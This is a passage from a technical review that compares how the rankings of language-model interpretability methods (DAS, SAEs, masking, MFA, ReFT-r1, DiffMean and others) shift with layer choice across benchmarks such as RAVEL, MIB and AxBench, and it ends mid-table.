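*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest comparison across layers since then. Its method trains a second network, called a hypernetwork. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's internal states on both texts, then selects the tokens and builds a subspace for the exchange. MDAS instead learns one fixed subspace per attribute and always uses the last token of the entity's name.

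Sun and colleagues reran MDAS on Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained an SAE as well, for a comparison of feature sizes, but their main results leave out DAS, masking and the adversarial probe. Their test prompts are new while most of the entities are familiar, so RAVEL's Context split is the closest match. The scores below for Llama3-8B are the averages of their Cause and Iso scores:

| Entity type | MDAS, Llama2-7B (Context split) | MDAS, Llama3-8B | HyperDAS, Llama3-8B |
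|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 70.6 | 66.9 | 82.4 |
| Nobel laureates | 69.2 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Verbs | 53.8 | 77.0 | 96.0 |
| Physical objects | 73.4 | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| Occupations | 60.9 | 69.4 | 74.8 |

HyperDAS averages 84.7 and MDAS 76.0. The description of the layer is again inconsistent. According to a caption, each method's results come from its best layer between 10 and 15, but according to the text, they all come from layer 15. The choice of layer could easily change the ranking for Nobel laureates, where HyperDAS leads by only half a point, but is less likely to change it for verbs, where the lead is 19 points.

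For cities, Sun and colleagues also ran both methods at every second layer, starting from the embeddings. They report that HyperDAS beats MDAS at every layer tested and that both peak around layer 15, just under halfway up the model. They publish the results as curves without exact scores, so the size of the lead at each layer is uncertain. The results are still direct evidence that the ranking holds across the whole model, at least for these two methods and one type of entity.

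HyperDAS may be less sensitive to depth than MDAS because it can edit different tokens and because its hypernetwork can read every layer of the model when selecting what to exchange, even though the exchange happens at a single layer. At layer 15, HyperDAS mostly edits the entity's name, but at layer 29 it often edits punctuation in JSON prompts, an unexpected place to find attributes. MDAS must edit the entity's name at every layer, so a low score at layer 29 may result as much from editing the wrong token as from editing the wrong layer.

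That freedom accounts for much of HyperDAS's lead. The version in the table can read an attribute from one token of a name and write it to a different one. A variant that treats the two texts alike averages 76.9, less than a point above MDAS, and scores lower than MDAS on laureates, verbs and occupations.

Layer 7 may have been too early in RAVEL for entity types other than cities. In the two MDAS columns, those types moved from layer 7 to somewhere between layers 10 and 15 on the newer model, and their scores rose by 6 to 23 points. Cities were tested near the middle of both models, and their score was 3.7 points lower on the newer one.

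The change of model or differences in training could also explain the rise. Sun and colleagues also dropped two of the four verb attributes, keeping only past tense and singular, but that probably isn't why verbs improved, because MDAS averaged just 46.5 on those two attributes in Llama2-7B.

For cities, the peak near layer 15 fits the earlier evidence from 32-layer models, which pointed to layer 16 for country and layer 14 for language. *Bucketing the Good Apples* and Shafran and colleagues' MFA study cover only cities, so we can't tell from either whether layer 7 suits the other entity types.

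### The same cities at two layers of GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, hold the type of entity fixed while the layer changes, which RAVEL's main table does not. They tried to separate country from continent for 40 cities with single-token names, in a model with 12 layers. They compared DAS with four public SAEs and with the model's own neurons, using a learned mask to choose what to exchange in each case. These are the Disentangle scores for country:

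| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 59 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 54 | 44 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |

DAS scores far higher than the other methods at both layers. Its score stays at about 95 through the first seven layers and then declines. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute the decline to the model moving the information away from the city's token.

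Lower in the ranking, the Bloom SAE trails both Apollo SAEs by at least 11 points at layer 1 but leads them by 20 at layer 5. The scores for continent show the same reversal. The OpenAI SAE also drops from just above the neurons to just below them, but with about 320 test exchanges per attribute, gaps of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

However, none of the methods in the reversal isolates country. The mask over neurons swaps 89% of them to change the country and only 12% to change the continent, which is close to swapping everything in the first case and nothing in the second. Doing exactly that would always get the country right, but would get the continent right only when the two cities share one. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, this approach scores about 73 without separating country from continent. The neurons and the OpenAI SAE score roughly that, and the other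 three SAEs score lower.

The reversal therefore shows which SAE damages the model's answers least at each layer. On the country-test prompts, when the model runs on vectors rebuilt by the Bloom SAE with no exchange, it answers 56% correctly at layer 1 and 77% at layer 5. Better rebuilding can't be the whole explanation, because the Apollo e2e SAE improves from 67% to 83% on the same check while its Disentangle score falls by 10 points.

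## Best layer against average over layers in the MIB benchmark

Unlike the GPT-2 comparison, which covers two layers of a small model, MIB covers every layer of larger models. For each sweep over layers, it reports only the average score and the score at the best layer. These two scores sometimes rank the methods differently, so MIB's results table shows how much a ranking depends on which one is used.

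### From a hypothesis to a score

MIB's causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about how a language model solves a task, written as a causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the position of the right option in the list (the order variable) and then looks up the letter at that position (the answer variable).

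The next step is to find each variable inside the language model. This requires a featurizer, an invertible function that rewrites a vector as a list of features, and a choice of which features should carry the variable. In DAS, the featurizer is a learned rotation. The masking method learns a mask over neurons (the vector's own entries), the PCA method learns one over principal components, and the SAE method learns one over latents.

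Suppose, for example, that the base prompt is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual prompt is 30 + 47. The hypothesised variable is the carry, which is 1 in the base prompt and 0 in the counterfactual. Setting it to 0 in the causal model changes the answer from 42 to 32. The test counts as a success if the language model also answers 32 when the chosen features are replaced with their values from the counterfactual prompt.

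Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompt pairs, $b$ is the base prompt and $c$ is the counterfactual. $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model with variable $X$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the language model with features $\Pi$. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues drop the pairs in which the language model gets either prompt wrong without any intervention.

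### Two numbers from one sweep

Mueller and colleagues keep each method's better token position at every layer before they aggregate. For method $m$, layer $l$ and token $p$:

$$s_{m,l} = \max_{p}\,\text{IIA}_{m,l,p}$$

$$\text{average}_m = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}s_{m,l} \qquad \text{best}_m = \max_{l}\,s_{m,l}$$

Two methods can use different tokens at the same layer, and one method's best score can come from an early layer and the other's from a late layer. The average over layers counts all $L$ layers equally, including those where the model hasn't yet computed the variable.

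These are the published scores, with the average first and the best layer second:

| Variable | Model | DAS | Masking | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy), answer | Gemma-2 | 88 / 94 | 82 / 99 | 78 / 98 | 70 / 89 | 63 / 100 |
| ARC (Easy), answer | Llama-3.1 | 88 / 99 | 85 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 74 / 94 | 68 / 100 |
| ARC (Easy), order | Gemma-2 | 76 / 88 | 63 / 80 | 64 / 81 | 54 / 70 | 43 / 74 |
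| ARC (Easy), order | Llama-3.1 | 74 / 84 | 69 / 82 | 72 / 83 | 55 / 67 | 47 / 72 |
| Object colours, answer | Gemma-2 | 95 / 97 | 84 / 99 | 57 / 96 | 73 / 90 | 61 / 100 |
| Object colours, answer | Llama-3.1 | 94 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 65 / 99 | 80 / 99 | 77 / 100 |
| Object colours, answer | Qwen-2.5 | 86 / 95 | 46 / 94 | 22 / 76 | – | 35 / 99 |
| Object colours, order | Gemma-2 | 77 / 93 | 63 / 84 | 52 / 81 | 51 / 65 | 44 / 77 |
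| Object colours, order | Llama-3.1 | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 74 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
| Object colours, order | Qwen-2.5 | 78 / 100 | 60 / 99 | 54 / 100 | – | 49 / 99 |
| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 31 / 35 | 33 / 43 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 44 | 29 / 35 |
| Addition, carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 37 / 56 | 38 / 55 | 35 / 45 |
| City, continent | Gemma-2 | 75 / 85 | 66 / 71 | 63 / 70 | 64 / 72 | 48 / 62 |
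| City, continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 62 / 74 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
| City, country | Gemma-2 | 57 / 67 | 53 / 65 | 47 / 53 | 49 / 56 | 49 / 57 |
| City, country | Llama-3.1 | 58 / 64 | 53 / 59 | 48 / 54 | 50 / 57 | 47 / 53 |
| City, language | Gemma-2 | 62 / 70 | 54 / 58 | 50 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 45 / 56 |
| City, language | Llama-3.1 | 63 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 53 / 57 | 55 / 57 | 47 / 57 |

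ARC (Easy) is a set of grade-school science questions. The object-colour questions, which MIB calls MCQA, state a fact such as "a box is brown" and then ask about it.

### Why the whole vector comes last on one count and first on the other

The clearest reversal is in the top row, which covers the answer variable on ARC (Easy) in Gemma-2. The order by average over layers is DAS (88), masking (82), PCA (78), SAE (70) and whole vector (63). The order by best layer is whole vector (100), masking (99), PCA (98), DAS (94) and SAE (89). Six of the ten pairs of methods change order.

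Choosing the best layer instead of averaging over layers raises some methods' scores much more than others. The gain is 6 points for DAS, 17 for masking, 20 for PCA, 19 for the SAE and 37 for the whole vector. DAS has less room to improve because its average is already 88 out of 100. But that limit can't explain why three methods score lower than DAS on average and higher when each method is scored at its best layer.

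This happens because the model computes its next word only from the last layer's vector at the last token. Replacing that whole vector with the one from another prompt must produce the other prompt's answer, and Mueller and colleagues point out that this success is logically guaranteed. The swap has nothing else to disturb there. A best score of 100 therefore shows that some layer carries the answer, which is true of any working model, but doesn't show that a method can separate the answer from anything else.

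At the other sites, the answer letter is mixed with information about its position, so exchanging the whole activation fails. Mueller and colleagues show this in layer-by-layer curves for the object-colour task in Gemma-2. DAS can separate the letter at nearly every layer there, which raises its average score over layers.

The settings may also lower the scores of DAS and the SAE at the last layer. Mueller and colleagues fix DAS's subspace for the answer at half the dimensions of the residual stream, so DAS can't exchange the whole vector even when that would be correct, whereas a mask over neurons can select all of them. The SAE exchange always keeps the part of the base prompt's vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Mueller and colleagues didn't test how much these settings matter, but DAS reaches 99 in Llama-3.1 with the same limit on its subspace, so that limit can't always lower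 the score much.

### The order variable is harder to satisfy by accident

MIB uses three kinds of counterfactual for multiple-choice questions. They change the position of the right option, the letters that label the options, or both. Suppose the base prompt lists A gray, B black, C white, D brown, and the answer is D. With invented letters for the second prompt, the correct outputs are:

| What the second prompt changes | Its own answer | Correct after exchanging the answer | Correct after exchanging the order |
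|---|---|---|---|
| Position (brown is second) | B | B | B |
| Letters (P, Q, R, S) | S | S | D |
| Both | Q | Q | B |

Swapping the whole vector at the end of the model always produces the second prompt's answer. That is right in all three rows for the answer variable but only in the first row for the order variable. Changing nothing produces D, which is right only in the second row for the order variable. If the three kinds of counterfactual count equally, both strategies should score about 33 on order. This fits the layer-by-layer results for Llama-3.1 in Shafran and colleagues' MFA study, where PCA, the SAE and MFA score between 33 and 34 at layer 16.

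A high order score therefore requires a site that carries the position and a method that swaps the position without also transferring the letter. On ARC (Easy), DAS scores highest in both models, whether scores are averaged over layers or taken at the best layer. In Gemma-2, it leads by 12 points on average and 7 at the best layer. In Llama-3.1, it leads PCA by only 2 points on average and 1 at the best layer.

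The order variable is not always a strict test, though. In Qwen-2.5, exchanging the whole vector scores 99 at the best layer, and the other three methods score 99 or 100. Evidently, some site in that model carries the position with almost no interfering information. The best-layer scores are too close to rank the methods by, but the averages over layers still range from 49 to 78.

### City attributes and one-point gaps

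For the city attributes, DAS ranks first in all six rows, both by average over layers and at the best layer. It leads the next method by 4 to 9 points on average and by 2 to 13 at the best layer. The narrowest lead is for country in Gemma-2, where masking reaches 65 and DAS 67 at the best layer. Chance on these attributes is at least 50, so 2 points is a larger share of the usable range than it would be if chance were 0.

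Some lower-ranked methods change places between the average over layers and the best layer. For continent in Gemma-2, masking scores higher than the SAE on average (66 to 64) but lower at the best layer (71 to 72). The same two methods swap for language in Gemma-2, where masking leads 54 to 53 on average and trails 58 to 59 at the best layer. For continent in Llama-3.1, the SAE leads PCA by 2 points on average and trails it by 2 at the best layer.

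A one-point gap is too small to support a ranking. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list 1,000 test examples for the city task. With that many cases, the standard error of a score $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. The error of the difference between two methods would be about 2 points if their mistakes were independent, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same prompts. Picking the best of 26 layers and two tokens also favours scores that happened to come out high.

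ARC (Easy) has 1,188 test questions. Even after Mueller and colleagues remove the ones the model gets wrong, a score of 94 should have a standard error of about a point, so masking's 5-point lead over DAS at the best layer is unlikely to be noise. The object-colour task has only 50 questions in each test set, so small differences there mean little.

Averages also have a weakness, because they depend on which layers are included. In Shafran and colleagues' results for continent in Gemma-2, masking averages 65.7 over all 26 layers and the SAE averages 63.5. About 60% of masking's lead comes from the first four layers, where the SAE does very badly. Over the remaining 22 layers, masking leads by 1 point, so a researcher who started the sweep at layer 4 would have judged the two methods about equal.

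### The benchmark's general claims on both counts

Mueller and colleagues draw three general conclusions from their results. DAS is consistently best. SAE features and principal components are no better than neurons. And the SAE is the worst method apart from the whole-vector baseline. The table has 18 rows, 16 of which include an SAE:

| Comparison | Rows | True by average | True at best layer |
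|---|---|---|---|
| DAS ranks first | 18 | 17 | 11, plus 2 ties |
| Masking on neurons beats the SAE | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA beats the SAE | 16 | 5, plus 1 tie | 9, plus 3 ties |
| The SAE beats the whole vector | 16 | 15, plus 1 tie | 6, plus 1 tie |

The claim about DAS holds up well when scores are averaged over layers. At the best layer, DAS matches or beats the other methods in all but five rows. Four of those are for the answer variable, where the best layer doesn't test isolation, and the fifth is for carrying in Gemma-2, where Mueller and colleagues consider all the results to be at chance. DAS also has the lowest error for both variables in the GPT-2 task on attention heads, although its lead over masking for one variable is only 0.02.

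DAS's best score of 65 for carrying in Llama-3.1 also needs caution. In half of the test pairs, the two prompts are matched so that the carry always changes the tens digit of the answer. In these pairs, exchanging the tens digit would look exactly like exchanging the carry. Mueller and colleagues think DAS exchanged the tens digit, because it fails completely on the other half, where the pairs are random.

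The comparison between SAEs and neurons changes the least of the three between best-layer and average scores. SAEs score higher than neurons in three rows at the best layer, each by one point, and in none on average. PCA also scores higher than neurons in a few rows by either measure, but never by more than 3 points. In these results, neither measure gives a reason to prefer SAE latents to neurons for finding known variables.

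The SAE's rank near the bottom depends much more on whether scores are averaged over layers or taken from the best layer. The SAE beats PCA in 10 of 16 rows on average, but in only 4 at the best layer, where PCA wins 9. The largest change is for the answer variable in the object-colour task in Gemma-2, where the SAE leads PCA by 16 points on average and trails by 6 at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe PCA as very poor on this task and suspect that roughly 100 training examples are too few to estimate good components. But PCA's best-layer scores in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 are close to those of masking on neurons, so in these models PCA does poorly only at some layers.

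### New DAS variants in the shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. In the causal variable track, one team submitted two extensions of DAS. The more powerful one adds a small neural network to the featurizer during training so that it can combine features non-linearly. The simpler one, which Arad and colleagues call orthogonal, applies only a fixed tanh function.

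Arad and colleagues report both aggregates. These are the results for Llama-3.1, again with the average first:

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, continent | 75 / 83 | 84 / 89 | 83 / 89 |
| City, country | 58 / 64 | 70 / 79 | 70 / 78 |
| City, language | 63 / 70 | 72 / 79 | 72 / 79 |
| Object colours, answer | 94 / 100 | – | 95 / 100 |
| Object colours, order | 77 / 91 | – | 81 / 94 |
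| Addition, carry | 54 / 65 | 53 / 65 | – |

For cities, both new methods beat DAS by 6 to 15 points, whether scored at the best layer or averaged over layers. Sampling error can't explain gaps that large. But the orthogonal version only matches DAS for carrying, and in Qwen-2.5 its average is 4 points higher than DAS's for the answer variable but no higher for order.

The baseline rows match the ones Mueller and colleagues published, for both the best layer and the average over layers, so the organisers almost certainly copied them. A rerun would probably have changed a few scores by about a point. A difference that small hardly matters for gains of 9 or 15 points, but it makes the smaller gains in the object-colour task hard to judge.

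Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, a featurizer with no limit on its complexity can align any neural network with any algorithm. In their experiments, non-linear featurizers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In that case the score reflects what the featurizer has learned and isn't evidence of what the model computes.

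Sutter and colleagues repeated an early DAS experiment on a small network that judges whether two pairs of items both match or both don't. The first layer had been easier to align than later ones with linear featurizers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful featurizers. A high average over layers could therefore mean that a method isolates the variable at most depths, or that its featurizer is flexible enough to succeed at any depth.

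This is less of a worry for the shared-task results, because the simpler method does as well as the more powerful one on cities, so the extra network doesn't explain the gain. Arad and colleagues still ask for more validation. Training the same featurizers on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights would be a useful control. If they scored nearly as well, the gains over DAS would be weak evidence about the real model.

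### MFA's lead depends on the task and the aggregate

Shafran and colleagues rank MFA by its best layer and take the baseline scores from MIB without rerunning the baselines. For cities, they test three attributes (continent, country and language) in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. MFA beats the SAE and PCA in all six cases and masking in five. It scores slightly higher than DAS on continent, by 85.7 to 84.2 in Gemma-2 and 81.6 to 81.1 in Llama-3.1, but lower on country and language.

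The copied best scores don't quite match MIB's table. For continent in Llama-3.1, DAS has 81.1 instead of 83 and masking has 78.1 instead of 80. Shafran and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison also slightly favours MFA, because they tried several sizes of it and reported the best one, which they chose using the validation data rather than the test set. MFA's half-point lead over DAS is best read as a tie.

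The paper's appendix gives scores for every layer, so the averages can be calculated. In Llama-3.1, MFA averages 78.9 for continent, 58.8 for country and 63.3 for language, against 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. MFA is therefore ahead on continent and roughly level with DAS on country and language, where DAS leads by 1 to 2 points at the best layer. In Gemma-2, masking's lead over MFA on country shrinks from 5 points at the best layer to less than half a point on average. Masking scores high only in layers 15 to 17 and stays below 57 in all the others.

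Multiple choice shows a much larger effect. These are scores for the order variable in the object-colour task in Gemma-2:

| Layer | Masking | MFA | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.4 | 40.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 36.1 | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| 17 | 82.1 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 64.8 |
| 21 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 59.3 | 57.3 |
| Average of all 26 | 62.6 | 50.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 |

MFA beats the SAE by 15 points at the best layer but ties with it when averaged over layers. The SAE is ahead at 15 of the first 17 layers, and MFA is ahead at all 9 layers from layer 17 up. The SAE ranks second at layer 16 and last at layer 17. Each score comes from a validation set of only 50 questions, so a gap at one layer could be due to chance, but a pattern this consistent across 26 layers is hard to explain by chance.

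MFA is clearly better than the SAE here for a researcher who wants to exchange the order variable and can choose the layer. The average over layers is more relevant to a researcher who has to work at a layer chosen for other reasons. The two methods are equally good on average only because each does better on one side of layer 17, so the better method for that researcher depends on the layer.

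## Concept detection and steering at four layers in AxBench

AxBench covers only layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, but it reports scores for each layer separately, whereas MIB's main table gives averages and maxima. Readers can therefore directly compare method rankings between the two layers of each model, although the comparison is complicated because each layer has its own 500 concepts.

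### From a concept to a score

A concept in AxBench is a short description, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept has 144 training texts. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 72 of them by answering ordinary instructions while working in the concept. The other 72 are Gemma's unsteered answers and are shared by all 500 concepts at a site. The test set adds the misleading texts described earlier.

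AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a text with the concept above one without it, so at an AUROC of 0.966 the detector rates the wrong text higher in 3.4% of pairs. Wu and colleagues define the task using a text's highest token score, but in their results section they report using the mean. The choice could matter for a concept that appears in only one word of a long text.

Detection is also easier than it sounds, because a detector can do well by recognising which model wrote a text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, reaches an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical biases in text written by language models.

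For steering, they draw ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday requests. As a formula, the harmonic mean of the judge's grades for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and the fluency ($f$) is

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{c} + \tfrac{1}{i} + \tfrac{1}{f}}$$

Since only half of the instructions count towards the result, a method's score at one site averages 2,500 responses.

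In one published example, the concept is positive sentiment about enjoyable experiences and the instruction is to explain natural selection. Gemma-2-9B, steered with an SAE latent at layer 20, described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The judge gave the response 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 1.2. A response steered with ReFT-r1 at a weak factor stayed on topic, but the judge found no trace of the concept, so it scored 0. A method would match DiffMean's average of 0.158 at layer 31 if about one response in eight scored 1.2 and the rest scored 0.

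### Detection: a three-way tie that hides a reversal

In the table below, SAE-A is the SAE variant that picks its latent by AUROC on the labelled training texts. The supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained to make the model more likely to write the positive texts, with no training for detection. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs texts at random, subtracts one text's vector from the other's and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The last two rows don't use Gemma's layers. In one, GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly the concept is present.

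| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| SSV | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| SAE-A | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
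| GPT-4o-mini rating | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |

Averaged over the four sites, DiffMean scores 0.942, the probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, and Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among them. ReFT-r1 came first at three sites but fell behind the probe, DiffMean and SAE-A at layer 31 of the 9B model. Without that site, ReFT-r1 would have been the clear winner, averaging 0.961 against 0.950 for DiffMean and 0.940 for the probe.

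ReFT-r1 does much worse at layer 31, where it puts the wrong text first in 13.1% of pairs, compared with 3.4% at layer 20, and falls behind counting words. Depth alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because ReFT-r1 scores 0.965 at layer 20 of the 2B model, which is slightly deeper in relative terms (0.77 against 0.74). Either something about this layer of this model must also matter, or the training didn't suit it. Wu and colleagues tuned their methods on small sets of ten concepts and list one chosen learning rate per model for ReFT-r1, so a rate that worked at layer 20 may have worked badly at layer 31. Retuning at layer 31 alone would test this with little compute.

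SSV, the other detector trained through the model's output, also scores lower at the later of the two 9B layers, while the probe, which is trained only on labels, scores slightly higher.

Among the lower-ranked detectors, LAT leads the plain SAE at three of the four sites, including by 0.066 at layer 31, but trails it by 0.059 at layer 20 of the 9B model. These gaps are much wider than those among the top detectors at most sites, but both methods are so far behind the probe that few researchers would have reason to choose between them.

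For SAEs, AUROC depends far more on how the latent is chosen than on the layer. The plain SAE's AUROC changes by less than 0.03 between the shallower and deeper layers in either model. It rises by 0.156 to 0.293 when the latent whose description supplied the concept is replaced with the one that best separates the labelled texts. So even a plain SAE that scores 0.631 has another latent at the same layer that detects the concept about as well as a trained probe.

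### Steering: the same leaders with different leads

The steering results include two fine-tuning methods. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the vectors in the residual stream. For both methods, Wu and colleagues list layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 in the 2B model and layers 12, 20, 31 and 39 in the 9B model, regardless of which layer the other methods use. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept.

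| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
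| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Among the methods that add a single vector, ReFT-r1 ranks first and DiffMean second at all four sites. The few reversals occur lower in the ranking and involve tiny differences. At layer 31, for example, SAE-A leads the SAE by 0.003.

DiffMean's lead over the SAE in average score nearly disappears at the deeper layers. It falls from 0.120 at layer 10 to 0.027 at layer 20 in the 2B model, and from 0.131 at layer 20 to 0.018 at layer 31 in the 9B. Wu and colleagues also report win rates, the share of concepts on which a method outscores the SAE, with ties counting as half a win. DiffMean's win rate falls from 63.2% to 55.2% in the 2B and from 64.3% to 52.2% in the 9B. With 500 concepts, the standard error of a rate near 50% is at most about 2.2 points, so 52.2% could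 be chance unless many concepts were tied. Testing the 9B only at layer 31 would have given little reason to prefer DiffMean to an SAE, but at layer 20 DiffMean's average score is 69% higher.

ReFT-r1's lead over DiffMean barely changes with depth in the 2B model, from 0.336 at layer 10 to 0.331 at layer 20, but shrinks from 0.308 to 0.243 in the 9B model. Both methods score lower at the deeper layer, and DiffMean's score falls by a larger proportion. ReFT-r1's score therefore rises from 2.1 to 2.9 times DiffMean's in the 2B model and from 2.0 to 2.5 times in the 9B model.

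The most important reversal for choosing a method is between ReFT-r1 and LoRA. In the 9B model, ReFT-r1 leads by 0.630 to 0.602 at layer 20, but LoRA leads by 0.580 to 0.401 at layer 31. Their win rates against the SAE also reverse, with ReFT-r1 ahead by 83.6% to 79.9% at layer 20 and LoRA ahead by 81.5% to 76.0% at layer 31. The layer 20 results alone support the claim that one trained vector can match fine-tuning, while the layer 31 results contradict it. In the 2B model, the two methods are level at layer 10 and LoRA is well ahead at layer 20.

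The comparison isn't quite even. For each concept, Wu and colleagues use the best of 14 factors for each steering vector, but they score only one response per instruction for prompting and fine-tuning, which have no factor to adjust. This probably favours ReFT-r1 at both layers, which makes its small lead at layer 20 less convincing and its loss at layer 31 more convincing.

Methods that detect concepts well often steer poorly. The probe has the highest AUROC at layer 31 among methods that use the model's internals, yet it scores 0.099 for steering. SAE-A detects concepts much better than the plain SAE but steers no better. These gaps appear at all four layers, so they don't depend on which layer is chosen.

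### Each layer has its own concepts

AxBench's concepts come from descriptions of SAE latents, and each SAE belongs to one layer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team that reuses the data, confirms that each layer has a distinct list of concepts. Changing the layer in the tables above therefore changes both the vectors a method reads and the concepts it has to handle, as happens for ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

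The concept lists differ somewhat between layers. In the 9B model, concepts about code make up 25.6% of the list for layer 20 and 28.2% of the list for layer 31. In the 2B model, the share of concepts about ordinary text rises from 66.4% at the earlier layer to 71.6% at the later one. Other differences may be harder to count, such as how many concepts are tied to one word and how many are broad themes. *RepBench* (2026), which builds steering and detection data from public benchmarks, cites diagnostic work by Billa in which steering success varied sharply with both concept and layer, so neither effect can be ignored.

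Some methods make it possible to estimate the effect of the lists. Prompting and bag-of-words use no layer, and LoRA and LoReFT use the same four layers at both sites. If the deeper layer's concepts were simply harder, these methods should lose points as well. The table gives each method's change from the shallower site to the deeper one:

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
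|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting or GPT-4o-mini rating | +0.011 | +0.003 | +0.033 | −0.003 |
| Bag of words | +0.022 | +0.008 | – | – |
| LoReFT | – | – | +0.021 | −0.013 |
| LoRA | – | – | +0.004 | −0.022 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.013 | −0.097 | −0.124 | −0.229 |
| DiffMean | −0.002 | −0.034 | −0.119 | −0.164 |
| SAE | +0.020 | +0.028 | −0.026 | −0.051 |

In the 9B model, the four comparison methods change by at most 0.022 between layers, while ReFT-r1's steering score falls by ten times that amount. Its AUROC also falls, although both detectors that don't read a layer improve slightly. In the 2B model, the deeper layer's concepts seem a little easier, so the difference in concepts can't explain why ReFT-r1 and DiffMean steer worse there. It could explain small changes, such as ReFT-r1's detection gain of 0.013, which is within the range of gains for methods that don't read a layer.

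These comparisons can't exclude the possibility that one list is as hard as the other on average but suits some methods better. For instance, prompting may work better than DiffMean on a broad theme and worse on a concept tied to one word. Testing the layer-20 concepts at layer 31 and the layer-31 concepts at layer 20 could rule this out, and the data for it already exist. Only the plain SAE would be awkward to include, because its latents belong to one layer and the other layer's SAE may have no latent with the same description.

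### RePS: better training at every layer, with a smaller gain at the deeper ones

The paper by Wu, Yu and colleagues introduces Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), a training objective for steering methods. The usual objective, language modelling, makes a response with the concept more likely. RePS compares that response, $y^{c}$, with an ordinary response $y$ to the same instruction $x$, and trains the vector to widen the difference

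$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^{c}|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y^{c}\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response and $\beta$ gives more weight to $y^{c}$ when the unsteered model finds it unlikely. A matching term removes the vector's direction from the residual stream and rewards the ordinary response instead. The same vector can then add a concept or suppress it.

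The objective also works for LoRA and LoReFT, which Wu, Yu and colleagues again spread over four layers:

| What is trained | Objective | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
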